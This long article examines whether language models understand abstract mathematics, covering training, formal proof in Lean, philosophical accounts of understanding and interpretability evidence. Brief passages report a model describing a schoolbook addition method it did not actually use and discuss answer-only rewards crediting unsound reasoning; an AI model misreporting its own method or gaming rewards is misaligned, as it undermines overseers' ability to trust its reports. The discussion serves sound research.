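# Do large language models understand abstract mathematics, and what evidence would settle the question?

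## What is a language model doing when it does mathematics?

A large language model is a neural network, a program with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters, that engineers train to predict the next piece of text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. In 2026 language models proved theorems that had defeated mathematicians for generations, including the Riemann hypothesis, yet the best models still lose count of a few hundred identical symbols. Philosophers, mathematicians and computer scientists disagree about whether such a system understands mathematics, partly because they use the same words to ask different questions. Knowing roughly how the models come to do mathematics makes those questions easier to distinguish.

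### Learning to predict text

A model handles text in units called tokens. A token may be a word, a piece of a word, a symbol or a run of several digits, and each model has a fixed list of them. The largest model in the *K2-Horizon* (2026) family has a list of 250,624. Developers rarely publish their training data, but the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence released this family together with its data, so it is useful for seeing what a current model learns from.

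In the first stage, pretraining, the model receives a stretch of text and gives a probability to every token that could come next. The training procedure then adjusts the parameters so that the token that did come next becomes more probable. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Large Language Models for Mathematical Reasoning*, write the goal as choosing the parameters $\theta$ that maximize

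$$\sum_{t} \log \pi_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t}),$$

summed over all the training texts. Here $x_t$ is the token at position $t$, $x_{<t}$ is everything before it, and $\pi_\theta$ is the probability the model assigns. Suppose the text runs "2 + 2 = 4". A model that gives "4" a probability of 0.9 scores about −0.1 on that token, and a model that gives it 0.01 scores about −4.6. Truth does not appear in the formula. If a textbook has a misprint, the misprint is the target.

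The texts include web pages, scientific papers, computer code and a lot of mathematics. The *K2-Horizon* team started with about 250 million distinct mathematical problems. Programs had generated over 80% of them, including many questions about whether some large number is prime. Two earlier language models then wrote solutions with full reasoning, which the team did not check against known answers. The team argued that a solution with a wrong ending still contains thousands of tokens of valid steps and notation, so an error such as "2 + 2 = 5" is one bad token among many good ones.

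The approach seems to have worked. Before any reinforcement learning (the next stage of training), the largest model already scored 92.5% on the 2026 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students. Asperti, Naibo and Sacerdoti Coen (2026) hold in *Thinking Machines* that pretraining teaches a model to simulate the patterns of reasoning in human texts, not how to reason. The AIME score does not refute this view, but it does show how well simulation can perform when the texts contain a lot of worked reasoning.

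### Rewards for right answers

After pretraining, developers often train the model to reproduce expert solutions token by token. According to *Native Reasoning Models* (2026), reinforcement learning instead strengthens any line of reasoning that ends in a correct answer, without using an expert solution.

In a common version, the model makes several attempts at the same problem, and a program marks each one 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. If three attempts out of eight are right, the average mark is 0.375. Training then makes the tokens in each right attempt more probable, in proportion to the 0.625 by which it beats the average, and the tokens in each wrong attempt less probable, in proportion to the 0.375 by which it falls short. Over many problems, the model develops habits that tend to end in right answers. According to *Where and What to Reward?* (2026), reinforcement learning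 against such checks has become the dominant way to strengthen mathematical reasoning, in a line of work that runs from DeepSeekMath (2024) to DeepSeek-R1 (2025), both from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

Mathematics suits the method because a program can often compare a final answer with a known value. A simple comparison may give no credit to a model that writes 0.5 where the answer key has 1/2. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that current systems therefore add symbolic simplification and rules about format. Even with these additions, a muddled argument that happens to reach the right number receives the same reward as a sound one. Some developers therefore score the intermediate steps as well, and for formal proofs, described below, a program can check every step.

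### Written working, code and formal proof

A model's chain of thought is the working it writes before its final answer. At first, users had to ask for it with a phrase such as "Let's think step by step". A reasoning model produces it without being asked, often at great length, because reinforcement learning has rewarded it for doing so.

Writing out its steps gives a language model more rounds of computation and somewhere to keep intermediate results, much as pencil and paper help a person. The largest K2-Horizon model passes each token through 61 layers, whether the question is 2 + 2 or the factorization of a forty-digit number. But each token it writes becomes part of the text it works from next, so it can do more computation on a hard problem by writing a longer chain of thought.

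Language models can score much higher when they write out long reasoning before answering. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) compared two 32-billion-parameter models from the Allen Institute for AI. The older model, which answers without long reasoning, solved 49.2% of MATH, a collection of competition problems, and 0.9% of the 2025 AIME. The newer model, which reasons at length first, solved 96.2% and 78.1%. It was also trained on different data and with more reinforcement learning, so the written reasoning cannot explain the whole gain.

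Many models can also use tools. The model writes a short program, usually in Python, a computer runs it, and the output comes back as more text. The model can then multiply two 100-digit numbers without doing the multiplication itself, so a test result means little unless we know whether the model had access to tools.

Research work links thousands of such steps. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that an employee who is not a mathematician had asked an unreleased version of its model Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis, which holds that certain zeros of a function all lie on one line. Claude tried 650 ideas, and none worked. Told to try again, it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 copies of itself, which ran 2,400 commands, wrote hundreds of Python scripts, checked guesses against known zeros and reviewed one another's arguments. Claude still did not settle the hypothesis,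 but it proved that at least 67.2% of the zeros lie on the line, where the previous record was 41.6%. Anthropic's *How the one-half result was found* reproduces the transcript of one copy, which has 54 messages and 53 uses of tools over three and a half hours. That copy took its instructions from another Claude. "It predicts the next token" accurately describes every step in that process but explains very little about the whole.

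The last tool is formal proof. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Computers do the checking, and Lean is the program mathematicians use most often. In a proof that the square of an odd number is odd, for example, Lean keeps track of the assumption that $n = 2k + 1$ for some whole number $k$ and the goal of writing $n^2$ in the same form. The author supplies $2k^2 + 2k$ as the new $k$, and Lean confirms that $2(2k^2 + 2k) + 1$ equals $(2k+1)^2$. Authors can also build on Lean's shared library, Mathlib, which holds nearly 300,000 theorems from over 700 contributors.

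Until recently people wrote formal proofs by hand, which was slow. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 years of human labour by Hales's count. It was about 500,000 lines long. In 2026 Anthropic's system took 11 days to produce a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that was 13 million lines long.

Lean checks that a proof establishes the statement in the file, but not that the statement is the intended one. *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard on the Xena blog, gives an example. Fermat's Last Theorem says that $a^n + b^n$ never equals $c^n$ for positive whole numbers when $n$ is at least 3. Buzzard writes this in two lines of Lean that look right but are false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and $0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$. Lean accepts the statement, though it would reject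 any attempt to prove it. Somebody who knows the mathematics has to read the statement to catch the error.

### From school problems to research

In 2021 language models still got many grade-school word problems wrong. By the spring of 2023 the best of them, OpenAI's GPT-4, solved most such problems, but Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, recalls looking at the ChatGPT of about that time and being unable to imagine AI doing research-level mathematics. In 2024 a Google DeepMind system reached the silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, according to the timeline of Lean FRO, the organization that develops Lean. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* reports that several models solved five of the six olympiad problems in July 2025, and that models solved more than half of the ten research-level questions in the First Proof challenge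 the following February. According to Plus Maths' *AI versus mathematics?*, AI began to solve some of the hardest problems in mathematics in the middle of May 2026. On September 8 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a million dollars each. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed on November 20, and the Lean community's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it a day later.

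### Rotations and remainders

Most school mathematics is calculation, whereas abstract mathematics is about structure. A small example shows the difference.

Turn a square about its centre so that it lands on its own outline. There are four ways to do it: by 0°, 90°, 180° or 270°. Two turns in a row make another of the four, so 270° followed by 180° is 450°, which leaves the square where a turn of 90° would. Now take the numbers 0, 1, 2 and 3 and add them modulo 4, which means keeping only the remainder after division by 4. Then 3 + 2 is 5, which leaves 1. Match 0 with 0°, 1 with 90°, 2 with 180° and 3 with 270°, and one table serves for both:

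| Combined with | 0° / 0 | 90° / 1 | 180° / 2 | 270° / 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0° / 0** | 0° / 0 | 90° / 1 | 180° / 2 | 270° / 3 |
| **90° / 1** | 90° / 1 | 180° / 2 | 270° / 3 | 0° / 0 |
| **180° / 2** | 180° / 2 | 270° / 3 | 0° / 0 | 90° / 1 |
| **270° / 3** | 270° / 3 | 0° / 0 | 90° / 1 | 180° / 2 |

Mathematicians call each of these systems a group. A group is a collection with a rule for combining any two members, and the result is also a member. Bracketing doesn't affect the result, one member leaves every member it is combined with unchanged, and every member has a partner that undoes it. Because the matching turns one table exactly into the other, mathematicians call the two systems the same group.

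Filling in a cell is calculation, while seeing that the tables agree and using that fact is abstract mathematics. For example, 2 is the only number modulo 4, apart from 0, that gives 0 when added to itself. We therefore know, without checking the turns, that the half turn is the only one that undoes itself, apart from leaving the square alone. The same idea can show that two things differ. A rectangle that is not a square also has four symmetries (leave it alone, turn it halfway, flip it along either axis), but every one of them undoes itself. So we know that none of the 24 possible matchings with the numbers modulo 4 can work, without trying them.

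Calculation fails altogether for larger groups. According to Quanta Magazine, the shuffles of a 60-card deck form a group with about as many members as there are atoms in the observable universe. Nobody will ever write out its multiplication table, but mathematicians still know a good deal about it.

Even in the small example, people chose the notation of degrees and remainders, the question of whether two groups are the same, and what would count as showing it. In this sense, the problems that models train on are human-defined. People wrote the programs that generate millions of questions about primes, and people decided what the checkers that mark the answers should accept. Riemann posed his hypothesis in 1859, and experts in number theory had vetted its statement in Mathlib before Claude proved it.

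That leaves models more room to depart from what people have written than the phrase "human-defined" suggests. Models now write much of the training text for later models, including about 10 trillion tokens for *K2-Horizon*. And when training rewards a model for the right answer, the model can use any reasoning that reaches it, including reasoning no person has used.

### Three questions in one

Whether a model understands that two examples are the same group can be a question about ability. The model might be asked to find the matching between them when the problem doesn't mention one, explain why the symmetries of a rectangle don't match the rotations of a square, or apply a fact from one setting in another it has not seen. Reciting that the rotations of a square form the cyclic group of order four proves little, because many textbooks contain that sentence. Researchers can study ability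 with well-chosen tests, though philosophers disagree about which abilities, if any, amount to understanding.

The question can also be about mechanism. One system might add modulo 4 by adding and taking a remainder, and another by looking up sixteen stored entries. Both would give the same answer to every sum, so testing them on individual sums could not tell them apart. Testing addition modulo four million might, since the full table would have 16 trillion entries. Otherwise researchers have to examine the system's internal workings. Asperti and colleagues ask a version of this question about proofs: does a model internally keep and update a record of what it has assumed and what remains to be shown, or does it only produce the text that someone with such a record would write? The chain of thought complicates the matter because part of the record may be in the written text, where the model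 can use it without having stored it anywhere else.

The question can also be about meaning, that is, whether "90°" is about turning for the model or is only a mark that tends to appear near other marks. A pocket calculator adds reliably, and engineers know exactly how it does so, but hardly anyone thinks that "7" means something to it. Answers about ability and mechanism therefore do not settle the question of meaning, unless meaning consists in having the right abilities or the right mechanism, as some philosophers believe. Grounding is the usual word for whatever connects a symbol to the thing it stands for. With rotations, it is fairly clear what a person has and a text-only model lacks, since people have turned things with their hands. It is much less clear with the number 4, which nobody has seen or touched.

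## What counts as understanding in mathematics?

The numbers 5 and 13 are each a sum of two squares, since 5 = 2² + 1² and 13 = 3² + 2². Their product, 65, is a sum of two squares in two ways, as Diophantus pointed out in antiquity: 8² + 1² and 7² + 4². Whenever two whole numbers are each a sum of two squares, so is their product. *Mathematical Understanding* (Avigad, 2026) gives two proofs of this general result. One is easy to check, but its point is hard to see, while the other makes the result look obvious.

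### Two proofs about 65

The algebraic proof takes $x = a^2 + b^2$ and $y = c^2 + d^2$ and multiplies out:

$$xy = a^2c^2 + b^2d^2 + a^2d^2 + b^2c^2 = (ac - bd)^2 + (ad + bc)^2.$$

The last step works because squaring $ac - bd$ produces $-2abcd$, squaring $ad + bc$ produces $+2abcd$, and the two cancel. For 5 and 13, we can use $a = 2$, $b = 1$, $c = 3$ and $d = 2$. Then $ac - bd = 4$ and $ad + bc = 7$, and 4² + 7² = 65. Anyone who remembers school algebra can confirm every line. But the proof doesn't show where $ac - bd$ and $ad + bc$ came from, or why 65 also equals 8² + 1².

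The other proof uses the Gaussian integers, which are numbers of the form $a + bi$, where $a$ and $b$ are whole numbers (possibly negative) and $i^2 = -1$. The conjugate of $a + bi$ is $a - bi$. Multiplying a number by its conjugate gives its norm, and the norm is a sum of two squares:

$$N(a + bi) = (a + bi)(a - bi) = a^2 + b^2.$$

So 5 is the norm of $2 + i$, and 13 is the norm of $3 + 2i$. Since $-i$ is just as good a square root of −1 as $i$ is, any correct calculation stays correct if we replace $i$ with $-i$ throughout. The conjugate of a product is therefore the product of the conjugates, so the norm of a product is the product of the norms, which completes the proof. To write 65 as a sum of two squares, we multiply $2 + i$ by $3 + 2i$ to get $4 + 7i$, so 65 = 4² + 7². The mysterious combinations in the algebraic proof are the real and imaginary parts of this product. The same method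 explains the other answer, because $3 - 2i$ also has norm 13, and $(2 + i)(3 - 2i) = 8 - i$, so 65 = 8² + 1².

Somebody who has followed the Gaussian proof can also adapt it to new cases. If they replace $i$ with a square root of −2, the same argument shows that numbers of the form $a^2 + 2b^2$ multiply to give numbers of that form. For example, 3 = 1² + 2·1² and 11 = 3² + 2·1², and their product is 33 = 1² + 2·4². They can also see why the rule might not hold for sums of three squares, which would need a number system of their own. It does fail there, since 3 = 1² + 1² + 1² and 5 = 2² + 1² + 0², but their product, 15, is not a sum of three squares.

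Mathematicians want new proofs of theorems that have already been proved, and Avigad concludes from this that they are after something besides knowledge that the theorems are true. Being able to check a proof is therefore not enough to show that a machine understands it. Lean can check both proofs about 65, and hardly anyone thinks that it understands either of them.

### Understanding as a bundle of abilities

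On the ability account, a reader of the Gaussian proof gains the ability to do things they couldn't do before. Avigad holds that understanding a piece of mathematics means having the abilities needed to reason about it. Delarivière and Van Kerkhove (2021), in *The Mark of Understanding*, also defend abilities as the proper mark of understanding. This view fits the way people talk. If you ask a teacher what it means to say that a student understands complex analysis, the teacher will probably tell you which problems the student can solve and which theorems the student can use correctly.

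Avigad's bundle of abilities for the concept of a group, discussed in the previous section, includes stating the definition, finding and recognizing examples, telling different kinds of group apart, and applying theorems about groups. Someone with these abilities can see that the numbers 1, $i$, −1 and $-i$ form a group under multiplication, and that it is the same group as the four rotations of a square. They can also see that the positive whole numbers do not form a group under addition, because adding another positive whole number never undoes adding 3. And they can use the theorem that the size of a finite group is a multiple of the size of any group inside it to conclude, without checking each case, that no three of the four rotations form a group.

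Avigad gives no complete list and thinks there cannot be one. An expert's bundle is larger than a student's, and what belongs in it depends on who is asking and why. This is how he explains why people can understand what a group is to very different degrees, even though a thing is either a group or it isn't.

Nothing in this account excludes a language model. Avigad sets aside how a system comes to have its abilities, so that the same account covers students, computer programs, neural networks and whole communities of mathematicians. A machine would need to exercise the abilities on cases it had not seen before, since the definition of a group and all the standard examples are in its training data. The account sets no minimum for how many abilities are enough or how reliable they have to be. A model that can prove new theorems about groups but loses count of a few hundred symbols has some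 mathematical abilities and lacks others. On Avigad's view, a good description of which abilities it has and which it lacks may be a complete answer to whether it understands.

Many people find this unsatisfying. We explain a student's ability to solve unfamiliar problems by saying that she understands the subject. If understanding is just that ability, we have explained nothing. On this objection, abilities are signs of understanding, as a fever is a sign of infection. Avigad reports that researchers in mathematics education often take this kind of view, treating procedural skill as an outward sign of understanding and looking elsewhere for understanding itself.

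Avigad replies that abilities have an internal structure. The ability to add numbers of several digits depends on the abilities to add single digits and to keep track of place value, much as a computer program calls smaller programs. A map of these dependencies would explain a student's performance, including the mistakes. On this view, "she can do it because she understands" would mean that she has the component abilities and can combine them.

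This seems a good answer to the charge of emptiness, but it means that a test score alone no longer shows what a system understands, since two systems might give the same answers while relying on different component abilities. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) make this point using a distinction from cognitive science between performance, which is what a system does on a particular test, and competence, which is what it is in principle able to do. Performance is only defeasible evidence of competence. A model can score well because the test problems were in its training data (contamination) or because some superficial pattern happens to go with the right answers. It can also score badly for reasons that have little to do with the ability in question. Millière and Buckner therefore want carefully controlled tests on new material and experiments on the model's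 internal workings.

### Grasping the plan of a proof

In 1908, Henri Poincaré criticized people who merely check proofs. He thought most mathematicians want to know why the steps of a proof "are linked together in one order rather than in another," and that even correct steps look arbitrary until they do.

The philosophers Hamami and Morris (2023) develop this idea in *Understanding in Mathematics*, arguing that a reader understands a proof by reconstructing the plan behind it. The plan of the Gaussian proof is to find a number system where a sum of two squares is a norm, show that norms multiply, and translate back. Each step has a purpose in that plan, whereas the terms $-2abcd$ and $+2abcd$ in the algebraic proof appear because they happen to be needed.

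A more extreme case is Don Zagier's one-sentence proof that every prime number that leaves remainder 1 on division by 4 is a sum of two squares. For the prime 13, three triples of positive whole numbers $(x, y, z)$ satisfy $x^2 + 4yz = 13$, namely (1, 1, 3), (1, 3, 1) and (3, 1, 1). Zagier gives a rule, with three separate cases, that pairs such triples off. Here it exchanges (1, 3, 1) with (3, 1, 1) and leaves (1, 1, 3) alone. For any prime of this kind, the rule leaves exactly one triple alone, so the number of triples is odd. Exchanging $y$ and $z$ pairs the triples off differently, but because their number is odd, it must also leave at least one alone, and in that triple $y = z$. For 13 it is (3, 1, 1), which gives 13 = 3² + 4·1·1 = 3² + 2².

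Each step of Zagier's proof is easy to check, but it is hard to see why anyone would think of the three-case rule. Gupta and Pruthi note in *Beyond World Models* (2026) that many mathematicians can verify the proof without difficulty and still struggle to understand it. They borrow some tests from earlier work by Avigad to distinguish understanding from verifying. A reader who understands the proof should be able to tell the key step from the routine ones, explain why the steps are natural, and outline the whole argument.

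A machine could face the same tests, and Xing, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Primitive*, carried out something close to them. They took 182 problems from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions, and recorded the key idea behind the solution to each. A key idea had to say what makes the particular problem solvable. "Use induction" would not count. They then tested twelve models in four ways, and three of the models scored as follows:

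| Model | Names the key idea from the problem alone | Solves the problem | Names the key idea after reading a solution | Solves the problem when given the key idea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 82% | 67% | 100% | 87% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 59% | 51% | 98% | 72% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 25% | 53% | 92% | 79% |

All three models were very good at finding the key idea in a finished solution, which is evidence that they can do part of what Poincaré asked for. However, GPT-5.4 wrote the first draft of each key idea, which three human experts then reviewed, so its perfect score may partly reflect agreement with its own drafts.

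The smaller models, GPT-5.4-mini and Qwen3.6-27B, solved about the same share of problems, but Qwen could seldom say in advance what the key idea was. When Qwen solved a problem without having named the idea, the idea usually appeared in its working after a first attempt that did not use it, typically about a quarter of the way through. So Qwen found a plan by working on the problem, as people often do. A test that requires the plan at the outset would not measure this.

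Hamami and Morris distinguish the process of coming to understand something from the state of understanding it. A person who goes through the process usually still understands afterward. A language model's parameters don't change when it reads a proof, so whatever it gets from the reading lasts only while the proof or the model's notes on it remain in the text it is working from. Whether that counts as a state of understanding depends partly on where one thinks the state must be stored.

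### Rules without reasons

Teachers have a practical interest in this question because they have to find out whether their pupils understand what they are taught. In 1976 the British educator Richard Skemp distinguished instrumental understanding, or "rules without reasons", from relational understanding, which is knowing both what to do and why it works. He compared them to two ways of knowing a town. A visitor who has memorized a few routes can get around as long as they make no wrong turns, while someone with a mental map can recover from a wrong turn and find new routes.

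Skemp thought instrumental learning had some advantages, since rules are quicker to learn and produce right answers sooner. But a teacher can mistake one kind of learning for the other, or stop caring about the difference. *What is conceptual understanding?* retells an incident from a class that was using Skemp's textbook. Some pupils were writing "the set of {flowers}", although the curly brackets already mean "the set of". Their teacher told them to look at the example and write their answers exactly like that. The pupils could then get the notation right without learning what it meant.

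Stanley Erlwanger published the classic case in 1973. Benny was a twelve-year-old in an American programme in which pupils worked through booklets on their own, took tests, and moved on if they scored at least 80%. His teacher thought he was doing well. Erlwanger asked him to talk through his work and found that Benny turned a fraction into a decimal by adding the top to the bottom and putting in a decimal point. He therefore gave 5/10, 4/11 and 11/4 all as 1.5, which did not trouble him. To add 0.3 and 0.4, he added 3 and 4, counted two digits after the decimal points and wrote 0.07. Counting digits this way is correct for multiplication, where 0.3 × 0.4 is 0.12, and Benny had extended it to addition. He had also concluded that mathematics was largely guessing which answer was in the key, because an answer equal to the one listed was sometimes marked wrong.

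Benny's situation looks a lot like reinforcement learning on final answers, which also rewards a match with the answer key whatever the reasoning. But Benny met only a small number of similar problems, and his rules survived because the tests seldom exposed them. A model trains on a far larger and more varied set, so a rule that turns both 4/11 and 11/4 into 1.5 would soon lose it a lot of reward. The wrong rules that remain should agree with the right rule on almost all problems of the kind used in training. They would be harder to find than Benny's, and researchers would have to look for them with problems outside that range.

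To show relational understanding, a machine would have to solve problems on which a plausible wrong rule gives the wrong answer, and explain why its own rule works. The explanation alone is weak evidence. *What is conceptual understanding?* discusses how pupils can often answer supposedly conceptual questions with a learned procedure, and a language model has been trained on more textbook explanations than any pupil has read.

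### Looking inside

Carter (2024), in *Mathematical understanding*, compared how mathematicians, philosophers and educators describe understanding, and found that many of their descriptions, though they look incompatible, stress relations and unification, i.e. seeing how things are connected. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, start from the same idea and ask what it would look like inside a neural network. They propose three tiers of understanding, each connecting more than the one below it.

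A model has conceptual understanding of a thing when it has an internal feature that unifies the thing's many appearances. A feature is a direction in the space of numbers that the model computes as it reads. In Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, researchers found a feature that became active whenever the Golden Gate Bridge came up, whether in English, in another language or in a picture. When they set the feature to ten times its normal maximum, Claude said it was the bridge. This shows that the feature helps produce the output rather than just accompanying it. For mathematics, this criterion would require something like a single feature that responds to the rotations of a square, the remainders modulo 4 and the powers of $i$, even when the word "group" does not appear.

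State-of-the-world understanding means connecting features into facts and keeping those facts up to date. The main example is Othello-GPT, a small language model that learned the board game Othello from lists of moves, without seeing a board or the rules. Researchers used linear probes, simple formulas for reading a quantity from a model's internal state, to identify what was on each of the 64 squares almost perfectly. When they altered the model's internal record of a disc, it chose moves that were legal only on the altered board.

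This tier fits mathematics a little awkwardly, because Beckmann and Queloz define it in terms of facts that could have been otherwise, and 65 is necessarily 5 × 13. But a proof in progress does change, so probing a model for the record of assumptions and goals that Asperti and colleagues asked about would be the mathematical counterpart of the Othello experiment.

The highest tier is principled understanding. A model reaches it when it replaces a store of separate facts with a compact circuit that generates all of them. A circuit is a set of components that together carry out one computation. Beckmann and Queloz's main example is a small network that memorized sums modulo 113 and later computed them by adding angles on a circle.

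They call this kind of understanding crystallized, because it is fixed when training ends. Fluid understanding would mean working out a new principle on the spot. They noted in 2025 that language models usually had trouble doing this on ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles that require inferring a rule from a few examples. That evidence is already dated, because OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8% on the second version of the test in November 2026, according to ARC Prize figures quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

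Beckmann and Queloz caution that a language model runs a "motley mix" of mechanisms at the same time, many of them crude. One study found a circuit that correctly distinguished logically valid arguments from invalid ones. The model still tended to reject valid arguments with silly premises, because other mechanisms that responded to the content overrode the circuit. So finding a good circuit in a model does not show that the model's answers will depend on it.

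### Is a model of the world enough?

Gupta and Pruthi argue that having a world model, usually meaning an internal model of things and their changing states, does not amount to understanding. They use a thought experiment from Douglas Hofstadter to show why a world model is the wrong thing to look for. They don't argue that AI systems can't understand anything.

A computer could be built from dominoes that spring back up after they fall. To test whether 641 is prime, you put 641 dominoes in a row at the input and tip the first one over. Chains of falling dominoes then try possible divisors, and if one of them divides 641, a certain row of dominoes falls. That row never falls. Someone who tracked every domino could explain this by saying that the neighbouring dominoes never fell, and could explain the neighbours the same way. The better explanation is that 641 is prime, a fact that does not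 appear in any record of which dominoes are standing.

They make the same argument about proofs. Euclid showed that there are infinitely many primes by supposing that some finite list contains them all, multiplying the list together and adding 1. A system that tracked the state of the proof could confirm that adding 1 is a legal step, but it might still miss the purpose, which is to ensure that no prime on the list divides the result.

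Defenders of the theory could respond by letting the world model include abstract states such as "641 is prime" or "this step forces a remainder of 1". Gupta and Pruthi reply that this makes the theory irrefutable, since whatever a model turns out to lack, defenders can always add another state to the definition. Their reply is weakened by the fact that researchers can test for a particular state. They can look for it with a probe and then change it to see whether the output changes, as they did with Othello-GPT. A claim that a model represents the purpose of a step in Euclid's proof could fail such a test.

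The domino computer is also a problem for the idea of principled understanding. It uses a general procedure rather than a lookup table, and the procedure works for any number if there are enough dominoes. That is much what Beckmann and Queloz ask of a circuit, yet nobody would say that dominoes understand primes. One could answer that people designed the principle into the dominoes, whereas the small network found its method in training, or that the dominoes have no concepts for the principle to connect. Either answer implies that a good circuit is not sufficient by itself. For abstract mathematics the second answer seems better, because a mathematician who knows that 641 is prime can do much more with that fact than state it.

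### Many mechanisms at once

In *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026), Queloz and Beckmann address the problem left open by their caveat about mixed mechanisms. With people, they argue, we assume that a single understanding lies behind different abilities, so we expect a student who can explain a method to be able to use it, spot mistakes in it and predict its results. This assumption works well enough for people but fails for language models, where separate mechanisms may support each ability. Claude, for example, has explained an addition by describing the method taught in schools, though it had used a different one to get the answer.

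They compare a model to a jury that changes every morning. Each day's jurors read the notes on the table, add their own and go home. Some are experts, some are guessing, and nobody is in charge, but the jury must end with one verdict. They call this arrangement polyphonic, echoing the philosopher Mikhail Bakhtin's account of Dostoevsky's novels, in which many independent voices speak without a single governing vision.

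Their definition of understanding relies on sound circuitry, a set of internal components that matches the structure of the subject closely enough to give reliable answers when those components determine the answer. A model understands what it is doing in a given case if it contains sound circuitry for the task, the case activates that circuitry, the model applies it correctly, and the circuitry controls the output. The circuitry may be a set of rough methods that are accurate only in combination, and the model may use different circuitry on different occasions.

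This lets Queloz and Beckmann distinguish the depth of a model's understanding, which is how accurate and general the circuitry is, from its hold, which is how reliably that circuitry determines the answer. A model with deep understanding but a weak hold will make mistakes that look just like those of a model with shallow understanding.

A study of taxi routes shows how easy it is to confuse the two. Researchers trained a small model on lists of turns that took taxis across Manhattan. It almost always produced legal turns, but it did much worse when they forced it to make detours, and its output implied streets that could not exist. They concluded that it had not learned the map; it seemed to be like Skemp's visitor, with a few memorized routes. Beckmann, Queloz and a colleague later recovered an accurate map of Manhattan from the model's internal state. The mechanism that located the taxi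 on the map had failed on detours. In another experiment, models made mistakes in matching brackets because unreliable mechanisms outweighed reliable ones, and strengthening the reliable ones raised accuracy from about zero to nearly 100%.

Success can mislead in the same way. A model that reliably sorted film reviews into positive and negative was using actors' names to do so, and changing a name often reversed its classification.

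The polyphonic conception creates a difficulty for the ability account. In people, mathematical abilities tend to come together, so an examiner can set six questions and draw conclusions about the whole course. If a model can have some of these abilities without the others, a researcher has to test each one separately. Researchers can still use the ability account to decide what to look for, but a small sample of tests is much less informative about a model than about a person.

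The polyphonic conception doesn't count unused circuitry as understanding in the case at hand, so nobody can excuse a failure by suggesting that the model has the right circuitry somewhere but didn't use it. A more serious difficulty in practice is that researchers can't call a circuit sound without knowing what structure it ought to match. That structure is easy to specify for addition but much less clear for finding a research proof, where a model does a lot of the work in its chain of thought. Queloz and Beckmann treat room to write out reasoning as one of the conditions under which a model may or may not understand something. They also accept that nobody can yet fully reverse-engineer the largest models, so claims about those models have to rest partly on behaviour.

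They defend their definition as a guide to when we should trust a model's output. The definition leaves open whether the symbols mean anything to the model, which is the question behind John Searle's Chinese room and the puzzles about following a rule.

The criteria call for different evidence:

| Criterion | Would count for understanding | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Bundle of abilities | The model recognizes groups in unfamiliar disguises, rejects near misses and applies theorems in new settings | It states the definition correctly but misclassifies new examples, or fails when only the wording changes |
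| Grasp of the plan | It picks out the key step of a new proof, explains what the step is for, and adapts the argument to a changed theorem | It confirms every line but treats all steps alike, or carries the argument over to a case where it breaks down |
| Knowing why a rule works | It gets the right answer where a plausible wrong rule would give another, and its reasons match the method it used | Its rule fits familiar problems but fails outside them, as Benny's did |
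| Conceptual understanding | One internal feature responds to the same structure in different forms, and altering the feature alters the reasoning | Each form has its own unconnected feature, or altering the shared feature makes no difference |
| State-of-the-world understanding | A probe can read off the current assumptions and goals of a proof, and editing them changes the next step | Neither the internal state nor the written working contains a usable record |
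| Principled understanding | A compact circuit produces correct answers on cases absent from training, and disabling it removes the ability | The answers come from stored cases |
| Polyphonic understanding | Sound circuitry, possibly several kinds, controls the output across a stated range of cases | A shortcut controls the output, even if sound circuitry exists elsewhere in the model |

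## Can language models count?

Counting is a good first test of mathematical ability because the right answer is never in dispute, the task requires no special knowledge, and researchers can make as many new problems as they like. Current models count short lists well but miscount long runs of identical items, with errors usually starting somewhere between ten and a few hundred items. Researchers can partly explain these errors by examining the models' internal states.

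### Letters inside tokens

"How many r's are in 'strawberry'?" became the standard example of an easy question that language models get wrong. A language model processes the word as tokens, perhaps "str", "aw" and "berry", rather than as ten letters. According to *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), modern models mostly use byte-pair encoding, which builds the list of tokens from chunks of text that occur often. The model receives only an identification number for each token, and nothing in the number for "berry" shows that the token contains two r's. The model therefore has to learn spellings as separate facts.

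*SyntaxBench* (2026) found that a token covers an average of 3.2 characters in English and 1.9 in random strings, so most letters in ordinary text are hidden inside tokens. Models still learn a good deal about these letters. *Character Information in Language Models* (2026) reports that models store spelling information for each word regardless of the prompt, and that a later signal, which depends on the question, is stronger in larger models.

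In *CharBench* (2025), a set of four tasks about letters in words, models averaged 50%, and the best of them, GPT-4o, scored 71%. Counting a letter was the easiest task. By November 2025 the leading models could say how many r's are in "strawberry", but *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) gives examples in which small changes to the question still caused mistakes. Gemini failed when the question included an extra r in the word and a distracting parenthesis. These examples were hand-picked, so they do not show how often the models fail. The paper also presents evidence that developers had trained recent models on the original strawberry question, so a right answer to it is now very weak evidence that a model can count.

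A model can avoid the problem by first spelling the word out one letter at a time, which gives each letter its own token. A mistake in letter counting may therefore show only that the model doesn't know how the word is spelled. A test of counting itself needs items that the model receives as separate tokens.

### Counting identical items

Dai and Fan (2026), in *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models*, asked models how many times "a" occurred in a sequence such as "a, a, a, a" and told them to reply with a single whole number. They began with a one-item sequence, added one item at a time, and marked each reply right only if the count was exact. They disabled tools, so no model could write a program to count.

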